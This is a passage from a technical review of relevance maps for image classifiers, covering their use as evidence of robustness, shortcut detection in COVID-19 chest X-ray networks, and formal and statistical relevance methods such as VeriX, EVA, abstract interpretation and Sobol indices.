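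Atrey and colleagues recommend stating three things: which objects are relevant, what the network has supposedly learned about them, and how it should behave as a result. They tested three such claims by changing the game itself, whereas other researchers had only altered pixels. One claim was about *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The maps were bright around a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the network has learned to aim at such gaps. If so, the bright area should have moved with the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks, but its pattern and intensity changed.

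The other two claims concerned *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*. The displayed score was often highly relevant, which suggested that the network used it as a guide. When Atrey and colleagues manipulated the score, the network played worse to varying degrees, but the maps hardly changed. The researchers also had the impression that enemies became more relevant as they approached the player, but measurements from 1,000 frames showed no substantial correlation, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference.

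For the car classifier, an evaluator could predict that covering the wheels will lower the probability of "car" by at least 0.2 in at least 80% of 300 randomly chosen photographs. Anyone can check this by counting the photographs, so the result no longer depends on how somebody reads a heatmap. The choice of covering still affects the result, so it should look as natural as possible. ISO's draft already requires organisations to set thresholds in advance for other robustness tests. Fixing the sample in advance also prevents the analyst from picking maps that fit, but it would not remove a constant bias of 0.2 from any ratings that people still make.

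Control maps can remove this constant bias if the correct rating for them is known. Suppose the analyst also reads 100 maps from a network known not to use wheels, without being told which maps are which. If the bias is 0.2 for both networks, it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other. The standard error rises only from 0.05 to 0.07. The method fails if the analyst can recognise the control maps by their appearance, because the bias may then affect only the maps from the network being studied.

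A control network with a known shortcut can show whether relevance maps would reveal such a fault. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to rely on a marker in the corner of its training images. It was 98% accurate on test images with the marker and 63% on those without it. On the marked images, the highest relevance was in that corner in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps, but it was rarely in that corner for a network trained without the marker.

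When the marker was absent, Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner in 92% of the images, compared with 56% for the gradient. A reader who did not know about the marker might have dismissed this bright patch as an error in the map. The example is also easy because the marker was always in the same place, so success here would be weak evidence that the same maps could reveal a slight change in colour across the whole image.

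## Whether relevance results support a claim of robustness

Engineers often also conclude from relevance maps that a network will keep working when conditions change. This conclusion depends on two inferences, from the map to the features the network uses and from those features to its behaviour under new conditions, and experiments have shown that both can fail. For example, if the heatmaps fall on the car and not on the street, engineers infer that the network recognises cars by features of cars. They then infer that it will also recognise cars at night or in another city, because cars have the same features there. ISO's draft similarly presents relevance analysis as a way to measure how robust a system remains.

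### A correct map of a network that fails

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made test images by stacking two square blocks. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label. The other held a line pattern unrelated to the label. In one version of the dataset, the digit was always in the top block. The trained networks classified every test image correctly, and their gradient maps clearly highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern.

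An engineer would probably have approved these networks. But when the researchers put the digit in the bottom block, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The maps correctly showed that the networks used the digit, but could not show that they had learned to read digits only at the top, because every mapped image had its digit there.

In another version, the digit was placed at random in the top or bottom block. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they were not relying on it. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. As in the scooter photograph, the map marks these places because drawing part of a digit over the pattern would change the output.

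They also prove that leakage can be complete. In a simplified dataset, each input has many blocks. Half of the blocks can contain the signal, but only one does in any given input. For an idealised, infinitely wide network, the gradient can be equally large in every block that could contain the signal and zero in all the others. The gradient then shows which blocks matter somewhere in the dataset, but not which one matters for a particular input.

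### Small scores and a large change in output

Relevance scores can also look harmless when a network is very sensitive. Take a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, where half of the weights are 0.01 and the other half −0.01:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

With a baseline of zero, each input's relevance score is wᵢxᵢ, which is never larger than 0.01 in size. Even moving one input across its whole range changes the output by only 0.01. Now raise every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower all the others by 0.01. Each move adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output, so together they add

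10,000 × 0.0001 = 1

For a pixel, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the usual 256 brightness levels. Suppose the sign of the output decides the class, and the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outputs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.29, so a shift of 1 in the right direction can reverse almost every decision. A test with random noise would miss these reversals, because random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the output by only 0.01.

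A model that returns x₁ is the opposite case. Moving every input by 0.01 changes its output by at most 0.01, a hundredth of the change in the first model. Yet its heatmap has one bright point with a score of up to 1, which might look like a dangerous dependence on a single pixel.

For small changes of up to ε in every input, the largest possible change in output is approximately

ε · (|∂f/∂x₁| + |∂f/∂x₂| + … + |∂f/∂x_d|)

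The sum in brackets is 100 for the first model and 1 for the second. A gradient map therefore contains information about stability in the total of its values rather than their pattern. Software that scales each heatmap to its own brightest pixel removes this information from the picture. An evaluator who wants to use gradients as evidence of stability should report the total. Even then, the evidence applies only to small changes around one input.

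### Robust networks have clearer maps

The best experimental support for the engineers' reasoning comes from adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. Networks trained this way make fewer errors on images altered like this, though they are usually less accurate on unaltered ones. Their gradient maps also look much more like the object in the picture.

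Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why the two might go together. They define robustness at an input x as the length of the shortest change that alters the predicted class, and alignment as a measure of how closely the gradient g resembles the input:

alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

For a weighted sum whose sign decides the class, g is the list of weights, and alignment exactly equals robustness. In the model with 10,000 inputs, alignment is typically around 0.3, while the input vector has a length of about 58. With alignment this low, the gradient map looks almost nothing like the input, and a very small change is enough to reverse the decision.

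Neural networks follow this rule only loosely. Etmann and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, penalising the size of the gradient to different degrees, and attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On the digits, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off. For individual images within one network, robustness and alignment were strongly correlated on the digits but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. The researchers attribute the difference to ImageNet networks being much less linear. A clear heatmap of one photograph is therefore poor evidence that its classification is robust.

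A relevance map can resemble the object without marking the pixels that are useful for classification, so Shah and colleagues tested usefulness directly. In their test, DiffROAR, they rank each image's pixels by the size of the gradient and make two new datasets, one keeping only the top k% of pixels and the other only the bottom k%. They then train a new network on each dataset and subtract the accuracy of the bottom-pixel network from that of the top-pixel network.

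For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. For simpler networks, ranking pixels by gradient was no better than ranking them at random on pictures of clothing, but the results were positive on photographs of house numbers. After adversarial training, the results were positive on all four datasets. With 10% of the pixels kept, adversarially trained networks beat ordinary ones by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on the house numbers. In the experiment with stacked blocks, the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

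Like ROAR, DiffROAR has the weakness that it tests retrained networks instead of the one being explained. It also can't rank features that all carry the same information. The stacked blocks provide independent support, because the researchers knew which block mattered.

These experiments show that training a network to be robust tends to improve its gradient maps. Engineers need to infer the reverse, that a network with good maps is robust. A counterexample is the network that could read digits only in the top block, which had good maps without any adversarial training. Adversarial training also protects only against small changes of the kind used in training, so a gradient map that looks like a car is little evidence that the network will work in snow.

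### Whether stable maps mean stable predictions

Another version of the argument uses the stability of the heatmaps instead of their appearance. If a heatmap hardly changes when the input changes slightly, the prediction may also be hard to change.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prove a result of this kind. Suppose that a network gives each class a score and that the relevance scores for a class add up to that class's score. A photograph x shows a monkey, and an attacker alters it to x′ so that the network returns "fish". Adding up the absolute changes in the monkey map over all pixels gives at least the fall in the monkey score. The total change in the fish map is likewise at least the rise in the fish score. Since "fish" has overtaken "monkey", the two totals must together be at least as large as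 the original lead:

change in monkey map + change in fish map ≥ f_monkey(x) − f_fish(x)

If the original scores were 5 and 1, the two maps must change by at least 4 in total for the attack to succeed. If no permitted change to the photograph can move the maps that much, the attack is guaranteed to fail.

The proof is sound, but it does not make robustness easier to establish, because the maps add up to the class scores and a limit on how much the maps can change is therefore already a limit on how much the outputs can change. Comparing the maps of a few altered photographs does not establish such a limit. An evaluator also has to look at the maps for both the true class and the wrong class. When Boopathy and colleagues designed attacks to keep the true-class map as similar as possible, the wrong-class map still changed a lot, so somebody looking only at the true-class map could have missed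 the attack.

The connection between relevance maps and robustness is more useful for training. Boopathy and colleagues penalised changes in the maps and produced networks that resisted large attacks better than networks trained with leading forms of adversarial training. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used each image's saliency map to imitate adversarial training. This improved robustness on four image collections, and finer maps improved it more. The paper interprets this as a sign of a strong correlation between saliency maps and robustness.

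In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) first found that, as expected, stronger adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 35% and also made the maps harder to manipulate by their measure. They then tried to separate the two effects by adding a term to the training objective that either penalised or rewarded changes in the map under random noise.

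To test the maps, they altered one image so that its map would resemble another image's map, then measured the remaining distance between the two maps. They count an explanation as more robust if this distance is larger. The table below shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Distances are in units of 10⁻⁷, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Distance before | Distance after | Share removed by the attack |
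|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| Adversarial, map changes penalised | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| Adversarial, map changes rewarded | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |

Accuracy under attack stayed almost the same while the remaining distance varied more than fourfold. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust predictions and robust explanations are not inherently linked.

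This measure should be interpreted with some caution. Oddly, penalising changes in the map made the explanations less robust by this measure. The distances were already small before the attack, so the maps of different images may have become more alike. If robustness were measured by the share of the distance that the attack removed, the network trained with a reward for map changes would be the least robust of the three instead of the most. That network also classified only 39% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 67% for ordinary adversarial training. On the clothing pictures, accuracy under attack varied by more than ten percentage points between the training methods, so the robustness of the explanations was less clearly separated from the robustness of the predictions. But the CIFAR-10 results show that three networks can be equally hard to fool and have maps that behave very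 differently.

This is consistent with the proof by Boopathy and colleagues, which concerns a guarantee covering every permitted change and the maps of two classes. Measuring how much some maps changed does not provide that guarantee.

### How relevance maps helped to expose COVID-19 shortcuts

The strongest argument for using relevance maps in robustness work is that they have a record of revealing shortcuts. Ordinary testing is bad at revealing them because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, the test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data. A network that relies on a shortcut can therefore score well until somebody uses it outside the setting those data came from.

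In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a network with similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

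The researchers found the problem by testing the network on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, where it lost half of its predictive performance. They then used relevance maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. They calculated the maps with a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19.

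Besides examining the maps, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The positive marker multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million, and the negative marker divided the odds for the positive X-ray by about 280. Both effects were much larger than those of the random patches. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive ones, also raised the odds significantly. These results come from a few edited images, so they show that the network could use the markers and shoulder position, but not how often it did.

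DeGrave and colleagues also used a network that learned to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. It too changed the side markers and image borders, as well as the lungs. This second method was valuable because it did not depend on relevance scores.

Testing at other hospitals is not sufficient either. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a network that partly relies on sex will look accurate at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want explanations to be required before clinical use. Their case is good, because a test at another hospital can miss such a shortcut, and can reveal that performance has fallen without showing why.

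The number of maps also mattered. In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek explained that an AI system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable X-ray models.

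### Shortcuts that maps miss or invent

The COVID-19 networks' faults were easy to recognise, because a letter in the corner of an X-ray is easy to see and obviously irrelevant to the disease. Other shortcuts are harder to see and less obviously irrelevant. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes evidence that medical networks can use subtle signs of a patient's age, sex or race, or of the scanner's manufacturer, some of which people can't see.

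A heatmap may not reveal that a network relies on sharpness or contrast, because neither has a particular place in the picture. For example, a network that relied on sharpness could produce a heatmap centred on the lungs, because the lungs contain plenty of edges. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for these shortcuts in the data instead. It builds networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut and tests whether they can distinguish positive from negative X-rays. It finds both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals.

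A relevance map can look reassuring even when the dataset is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found signs of dataset bias, but their LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered potentially important. Radiologists who checked only the maps would have had no reason to suspect the bias.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tested the problem on networks deliberately trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. It counted a network as defective if adding the signal to other images made the network return the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. The maps usually revealed the tag and the stripes on images that contained them, but none of the methods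 reliably revealed the blur.

The maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For networks that classified dog breeds, integrated gradients scored 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it did not, so a bright tag on the heatmap was almost useless for telling the two networks apart. Maps may not help even people who know what to look for. Participants with SmoothGrad maps gave the defective networks a median rating of 3 out of 5 whether or not they knew about the possible shortcuts.

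*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* argues that the maps contain more information than has been claimed. For each of three artefacts, the researchers trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On simple computer-generated shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the image did not contain the artefact.

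This is good evidence that heatmaps contain traces of shortcuts that people overlook. However, the classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same shortcut and 70 without it, so somebody must know about the shortcut before building the classifier. The result does not show that the classifier would detect a kind of shortcut that was absent from its training data.

### Why a warning is worth more than reassurance

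Relevance maps are much better suited to showing that a network has a fault than to showing that it is robust, because a fault needs only one convincing demonstration, while a claim of robustness covers every condition in the domain. If a heatmap highlights a side marker, an evaluator can test the marker's influence, for example by swapping it. The test result counts as evidence whether or not the heatmap was faithful, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent on the test.

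When a heatmap shows no visible problem, reviewers have nothing specific to test, so its value as evidence depends on how often such maps would have revealed a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 networks have a serious shortcut. Reviewers looking at the maps raise an alarm for 12 of these 20 and for 8 of the 80 sound networks. They can check those 20 alarms with a follow-up test. Of the 80 networks that they passed, 8 still have a shortcut, so the review has reduced the risk only from 20% to 10%.

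If the shortcut is something that heatmaps cannot show, such as sharpness, the review may not reduce the risk at all. Reviewers would then raise alarms at the same rate for faulty and sound networks. If 20 of 100 networks are faulty and reviewers raise alarms for one in ten of each kind, 18 of the 90 networks without an alarm would be faulty, which is still 20%.

Looking at more maps can reveal a shortcut that is visible but rare, as Janizek's remark suggests, but not a fault that every map misses for the same reason. Three hundred X-ray maps that highlight the lungs can put a limit on how often the maps highlight something else. But if the network is judging the sharpness of the lungs, the next three hundred will also highlight the lungs without revealing the fault. Even a network with no shortcuts can be as sensitive to small input changes as the weighted sum of 10,000 inputs.

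Research increasingly pairs relevance maps with interventions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups recurring patterns in the maps, then intervenes inside the trained network to test whether acting on those regions changes its performance. *RoentMod* (2025) uses an image generator to modify chest X-rays, partly because experts would otherwise have to review large sets of maps by hand. The generated X-rays can contain errors, so radiologists need to check that the edits changed only what was intended.

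### Relevance as evidence in safety assessment

DeGrave and colleagues called for explanations before clinical use, but a summary of their study on the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's patient-safety website does not repeat that call or mention heatmaps. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (AHRQ PSNet, 2021) recommends better training data, a better choice of prediction task and validation at other hospitals before a system is used more widely. It is a short notice and not official guidance, but its priorities are reasonable, since all three measures can reduce or reveal a reliance on shortcuts even if nobody has suspected them.

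ISO's draft requires thresholds for other evidence, such as the percentage of failed tests, but it defines none for relevance. A collection of heatmaps therefore could not pass or fail an assessment on its own.

Two other provisions of the draft suggest a more suitable role for relevance analysis. If developers identify a new risk to robustness during design and development, they must define a new threshold for it. A heatmap that highlights hospital markers could reveal such a risk. The draft also describes test data made up of pairs that differ only in the condition under test, and an X-ray before and after a marker swap is such a pair. The assessment would then be based on the percentage of pairs for which the diagnosis changes.

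The same procedure would work for vehicles, where the draft suggests dividing the domain into weather, lighting and road conditions. If a car detector's heatmaps highlight the wheels, a developer could add hidden wheels to that list and test the detector on pairs of photographs, one with the wheels visible and one with them covered by snow.

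## Methods that prove or estimate relevance over a region or a whole domain

A test may compare pairs of photographs, one with the wheels visible and one with snow over them, but it covers only the pairs that somebody has collected. Other methods cover infinitely many inputs. Software can prove that no change within stated limits alters a prediction, and a statistical estimate can describe a feature's average influence over the whole domain. ISO's series treats formal and statistical assessment in separate parts, but both can be used to study relevance. For images, the proofs cover inputs close to a single picture. Results about a whole domain exist mainly for networks with a few meaningful inputs.

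### VeriX and the features that keep a prediction fixed

VeriX does not score features. It looks for a set of them that is enough to keep the network's prediction the same. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, call a set A of features a robust explanation of an input if the prediction cannot change while the features in A keep their values and every other feature moves by up to ε. The explanation is optimal if releasing any one feature in A as well could change the prediction. The method works as follows:

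1. Put the features in some order and start with two empty sets, A (fixed) and B (free).
2. Take the next feature. Let it vary by up to ε together with everything already in B, and hold all the other features at their original values.
3. Ask a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample, whether the prediction can change.
4. If it cannot, put the feature in B. If it can, put the feature in A and keep the counterexample, which is an altered input with a different prediction.
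5. Continue until every feature is in A or B.

In an example with nine features, the solver finds no counterexample for the first three, so they go into B. Letting the fourth vary along with them can change the prediction, so it goes into A. At the end, A contains features 4, 5 and 8, each with a counterexample that shows why it has to stay fixed. One pass is enough because B only grows, so if letting a feature vary could change the prediction early in the pass, it still can at the end.

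The small network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 0.5) shows how the result depends on ε and on the order in which VeriX tests the features. Suppose the prediction is "on" when the output is above zero, and ε is 0.3. If VeriX starts with x₁, the worst case is (0.7, 0.5), where the output is still 0.2, so x₁ goes into B. Letting x₂ vary too allows (0.7, 0.2), where the output is zero, so x₂ goes into A. Starting with x₂ gives the explanation {x₁} instead. Both explanations are correct, because fixing either feature is enough to keep the prediction on. If ε is below 0.25, both features can vary and A is empty. If ε is 0.5 or more, both must stay fixed.

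Wu and colleagues change each pixel in turn, much as in occlusion, and order the pixels from least to most effect on the network's confidence. For handwritten digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. An ordinary relevance score therefore helps determine which of many valid explanations the reader sees.

An empty explanation is the best result for robustness, since it proves that no change of up to ε in any of the pixels can alter the prediction. For one image of a zero, the explanation was empty when ε was 1% of the pixel range. As ε increased, more pixels had to stay fixed, including black background pixels. This makes sense, because a white stroke in the wrong place would turn one digit into another.

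The guarantee requires a sound solver, which confirms only true statements. For the explanation to be optimal as well, the solver must be complete, which means that it confirms every true statement. An incomplete solver sometimes gives up. VeriX then keeps the feature in A, so the explanation is still valid but may be too large. With an incomplete solver, the average explanation for a digit grew from 181 to 331 pixels. Incomplete solvers are nevertheless the only practical option for the larger networks:

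| Network | Solver | ε | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20 hidden neurons | complete | 5% | 175 seconds |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | complete | 0.5% | 854 seconds |
| Digits, 50,960 ReLUs | incomplete | 3% | 31 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 106,416 ReLUs | incomplete | 3% | 2.4 hours |

Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that helps an aircraft to taxi. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline, using a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels from a camera on the right wing. Because the output is a number, the solver checks that it stays within a permitted error. The explanations contained the centreline and the more distant line at the edge. They also contained plain tarmac at the bottom of the image, presumably because the absence of a line there is informative.

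The researchers suggest that modest changes, such as weather-related differences in brightness, would therefore not endanger taxiing, but this does not follow from the proof. The guarantee holds only while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a change in the weather would alter those pixels too. The conclusion would follow only if the explanation contained no pixels, and then only for that photograph.

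### Faster proofs and more complex networks

VeriX has to call the solver once for every feature, and each call takes longer on a larger network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shorten the calls by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network returns a range that is certain to contain the original network's output, so a set of features that is enough to fix the smaller network's prediction is also enough to fix the original's. If the proof fails, the software splits some of the merged neurons and retries. The method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

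Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors, which tests its explanations by sampling instead of proving them. The chosen features were enough to guarantee the prediction in 25% of cases for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10 photographs. Anchors took about a second or less per explanation, which is much faster than proving one, but it cannot replace the proof.

Releasing many features at once would save more time, but features that are harmless separately can matter together. In the small network with an ε of 0.3, either feature can vary but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with linear bounds on how much each rival class's score can rise relative to the predicted class's. The software adds up the worst-case contribution of each feature in a batch to that rise. It can safely release the batch if the total for every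 rival class is no larger than the lead that the bounds guarantee to the predicted class.

For one traffic-sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds per explanation, while an improved version of VeriX took 185 seconds. FAME's explanations were also slightly smaller, with 322 features instead of 338. For another network, FAME reduced the time from 56 to 5 seconds, but its explanations were larger, with 333 features instead of 313. FAME's explanations are valid but not always minimal, because the limits it uses are wider than the true ones.

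Boumazouza and colleagues also explained predictions by ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network from a verification competition, and believe they were the first to produce formal explanations for such a complex architecture. This is progress, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, about a fiftieth as many as a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. The limits also become less precise as networks get deeper.

### EVA and searching a neighbourhood without sampling

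Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues introduced EVA (explaining using verified perturbation analysis) in *Don’t Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2023). EVA scores every part of an image using bound propagation, which calculates the possible range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. If x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8, then x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.1 and 1.1, and the small network's output lies between 0 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits for infinitely many inputs at once.

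The limits are always valid but can be too wide, because simple ranges don't capture how neurons depend on each other. For example, if h lies between 0 and 1, the rule for subtraction gives a range of −1 to 1 for h − h, which is always 0.

EVA first calculates how far any other class could overtake the predicted class c:

AO(B) = max [f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ)]

The maximum covers all rival classes c′ and all permitted changes δ, which form the set B. Bound propagation supplies an upper limit for this value. EVA then holds a group of pixels u fixed, repeats the calculation and takes the difference:

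EVA(u) = AO(B) − AO(B with u fixed)

Suppose changes to a photograph of a dog could put "cat" ahead of "dog" by up to 3 points. If "cat" always stays at least 1 point behind when the dog's head is left unchanged, the head's score is 3 − (−1) = 4. A negative AO also proves that no permitted change can alter the prediction.

The search covers every permitted change, but the score is still not exact. Both of its terms are upper limits with unknown errors, so their difference may be larger or smaller than the true one. Tighter limits seem to help. Fel and colleagues used a test that deletes the most relevant pixels first, where a lower test score is better. The test score improved from 0.148 with simple ranges to 0.089 with the most precise combination of methods. With that combination, EVA came first in three of four tests on digits and took less than 3 milliseconds per explanation.

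EVA's guarantee does not extend to ImageNet photographs, because the networks used for them are so large that the limits become impractical to compute. Fel and colleagues instead sampled altered photographs to estimate the range of the activations near the end of the network, and used bound propagation only for the remaining layers. A sample can miss extreme values, so this version may overlook changes that matter. It took about a minute per photograph.

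VeriX and EVA each cover infinitely many inputs, but only inputs close to one picture. If every pixel of a digit can change by up to 5% of its range, the neighbourhood almost certainly contains no other digit from the dataset. VeriX's guarantee is narrower still, because it covers only images that match the original exactly at every pixel in the explanation.

### Abstract interpretation over a whole domain

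Bound propagation is a form of abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that replaces exact values with simpler sets containing them. Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, compares it to rounding up prices in a shop. If four items cost €14.20 in total and the shopper rounds each price up to a whole euro, the estimate is €16. A shopper with €16 therefore knows they have enough, but one with €15 gets a false alarm, which rounding up to half euros would avoid.

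If a network has only a few inputs, the starting set can be the whole domain. Urban's example is a toy network with 12 hidden neurons that tells pilots whether to land or go around, based on six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. The analysis checks whether the third input can affect the decision. It divides the domain into parts and propagates limits through the network for each part, with the third input free to take any value. If only one decision is possible in a part, the third input is irrelevant there. If the result is unclear, the software divides the part again or works backwards from each decision to the inputs that could lead to it.

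The decision was always the same in the half of the domain where the fourth input is in the lower half of its range. But the analysis found two points that differ only in the third input and lead to different decisions. All their values are at the ends of their ranges, so the points lie in a corner of the domain that a random sample would rarely reach. The analysis has a clear advantage here over averaging, which could have made the third input look irrelevant.

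More precise limits helped the analysis cover more of the domain in less time. With the smallest parts that Urban allowed, the analysis covered 77% of the domain in 9 seconds using simple ranges, or 84% in 65 seconds with a different setting. Using the most precise limits, it covered the whole domain in about 2 seconds because it needed fewer divisions.

Urban also calculated sufficient sets like those of VeriX, but let the free values range over the whole domain. For one landing, fixing the third value alone was enough to guarantee the decision, so the proof covers every landing with that third value, whatever the other five are.

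This does not extend to photographs. Halving the range of each of six inputs gives 64 parts, but doing the same for 150,528 pixel values gives 2^150,528 parts. Most of them would contain only noise, so even a complete proof would mainly concern images unlike real photographs.

### Sobol indices

A Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measures how much of the variation in a network's output comes from one feature. Its basic form is

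Sᵢ = Var(E[f(x) | xᵢ]) / Var(f(x))

To calculate the numerator, one fixes xᵢ, averages the output over the other features, and measures how much this average varies with xᵢ. The index therefore averages over the whole input distribution and is not specific to any single input. If the features are independent, the indices add up to at most 1, and any remainder is due to interactions between features.

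The total index includes these joint effects:

Tᵢ = E[Var(f(x) | all features except xᵢ)] / Var(f(x))

For the function x₁x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, both basic indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, so each feature matters, but only in combination with the other.

In the function x₁ + 5·g·x₃, x₃ matters in only 1% of cases. The function has a variance of 1.25. The basic indices are 0.8 for x₁ and 0.002 for x₃, while the total indices are 0.8 and 0.2. The total index for x₃ therefore includes an effect that is almost absent from its basic index. But the total index is still an average, and a value of 0.2 could equally result from a moderate effect on every input.

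A common method of estimating the indices runs the network about N(d + 2) times, where d is the number of features and N is often in the thousands. With N = 1,000, this means 8,000 runs for six features but about 150 million for all the values in a photograph. Fel and colleagues mention an image-explanation method also named after Sobol. It places many masks over one photograph, so it averages over altered versions of that photograph instead of over the domain.

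### Global probabilistic explanations

In a global probabilistic explanation, the aim is to find a few features that largely determine a classifier's predictions across the domain. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define the relevance of a feature set K as

relevance(K) = P(f(x) = f(z))

Here x is a random input and z is another random input with the same values for the features in K. For example, if K contains income and debt, the relevance is the probability that two random applicants with the same income and debt receive the same decision. The task is to find the set of at most k features with the highest relevance. In the local version, x is a given input and only z is random.

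Suppose the two labels are −1 and +1. The product f(x)f(z) is then 1 if the predictions agree and −1 if they differ, which leads to

relevance(K) = (1 + W(K)) / 2, where W(K) = E[(E[f(x) | x_K])²]

and x_K stands for the values of the features in K. For the label x₁x₂, knowing only x₁ leaves the average label at 0, so W is 0 and the relevance is 0.5. Knowing both features raises it to 1. W(K) is also closely related to the Sobol index, since it equals the numerator of the index for the whole group K plus the square of the average label.

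Relevance has to be compared with its value when K, the set of chosen features, is empty. If a classifier returns +1 for 80% of inputs, two random inputs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A relevance of 0.7 would then mean the chosen features explain almost nothing.

### Why small sets are hard to find

Finding the smallest explanation for a single input is extremely hard in the worst case. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues study functions of yes-or-no variables, which ReLU networks can represent. They ask whether some set of at most k variables can be fixed at their given values so that the output stays the same with at least a required probability when all the other variables are random. For any required probability from 0.5 up to but not including 1, this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, so it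 is among the hardest problems in a class far beyond practical computation.

Finding the smallest relevant set is hard because there are very many possible sets, about 6 × 10²³ for five values out of 150,528, and checking even one exactly means counting outcomes over all combinations of the remaining variables. Sampling makes the check manageable if a small error is acceptable, but the search remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, where d is the number of input variables. With α = 0.1 and d = 150,528, that factor is about 45,700.

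A particular network may have short explanations that are easy to find, but the theorem implies that no fast method can reliably find short explanations for every network unless P = NP. When a method returns a long explanation, the user therefore cannot tell whether the network depends on many features or the search missed a shorter answer. VeriX avoids part of the problem by accepting any minimal set, even if a smaller one exists, but each of its checks on a ReLU network is still NP-complete.

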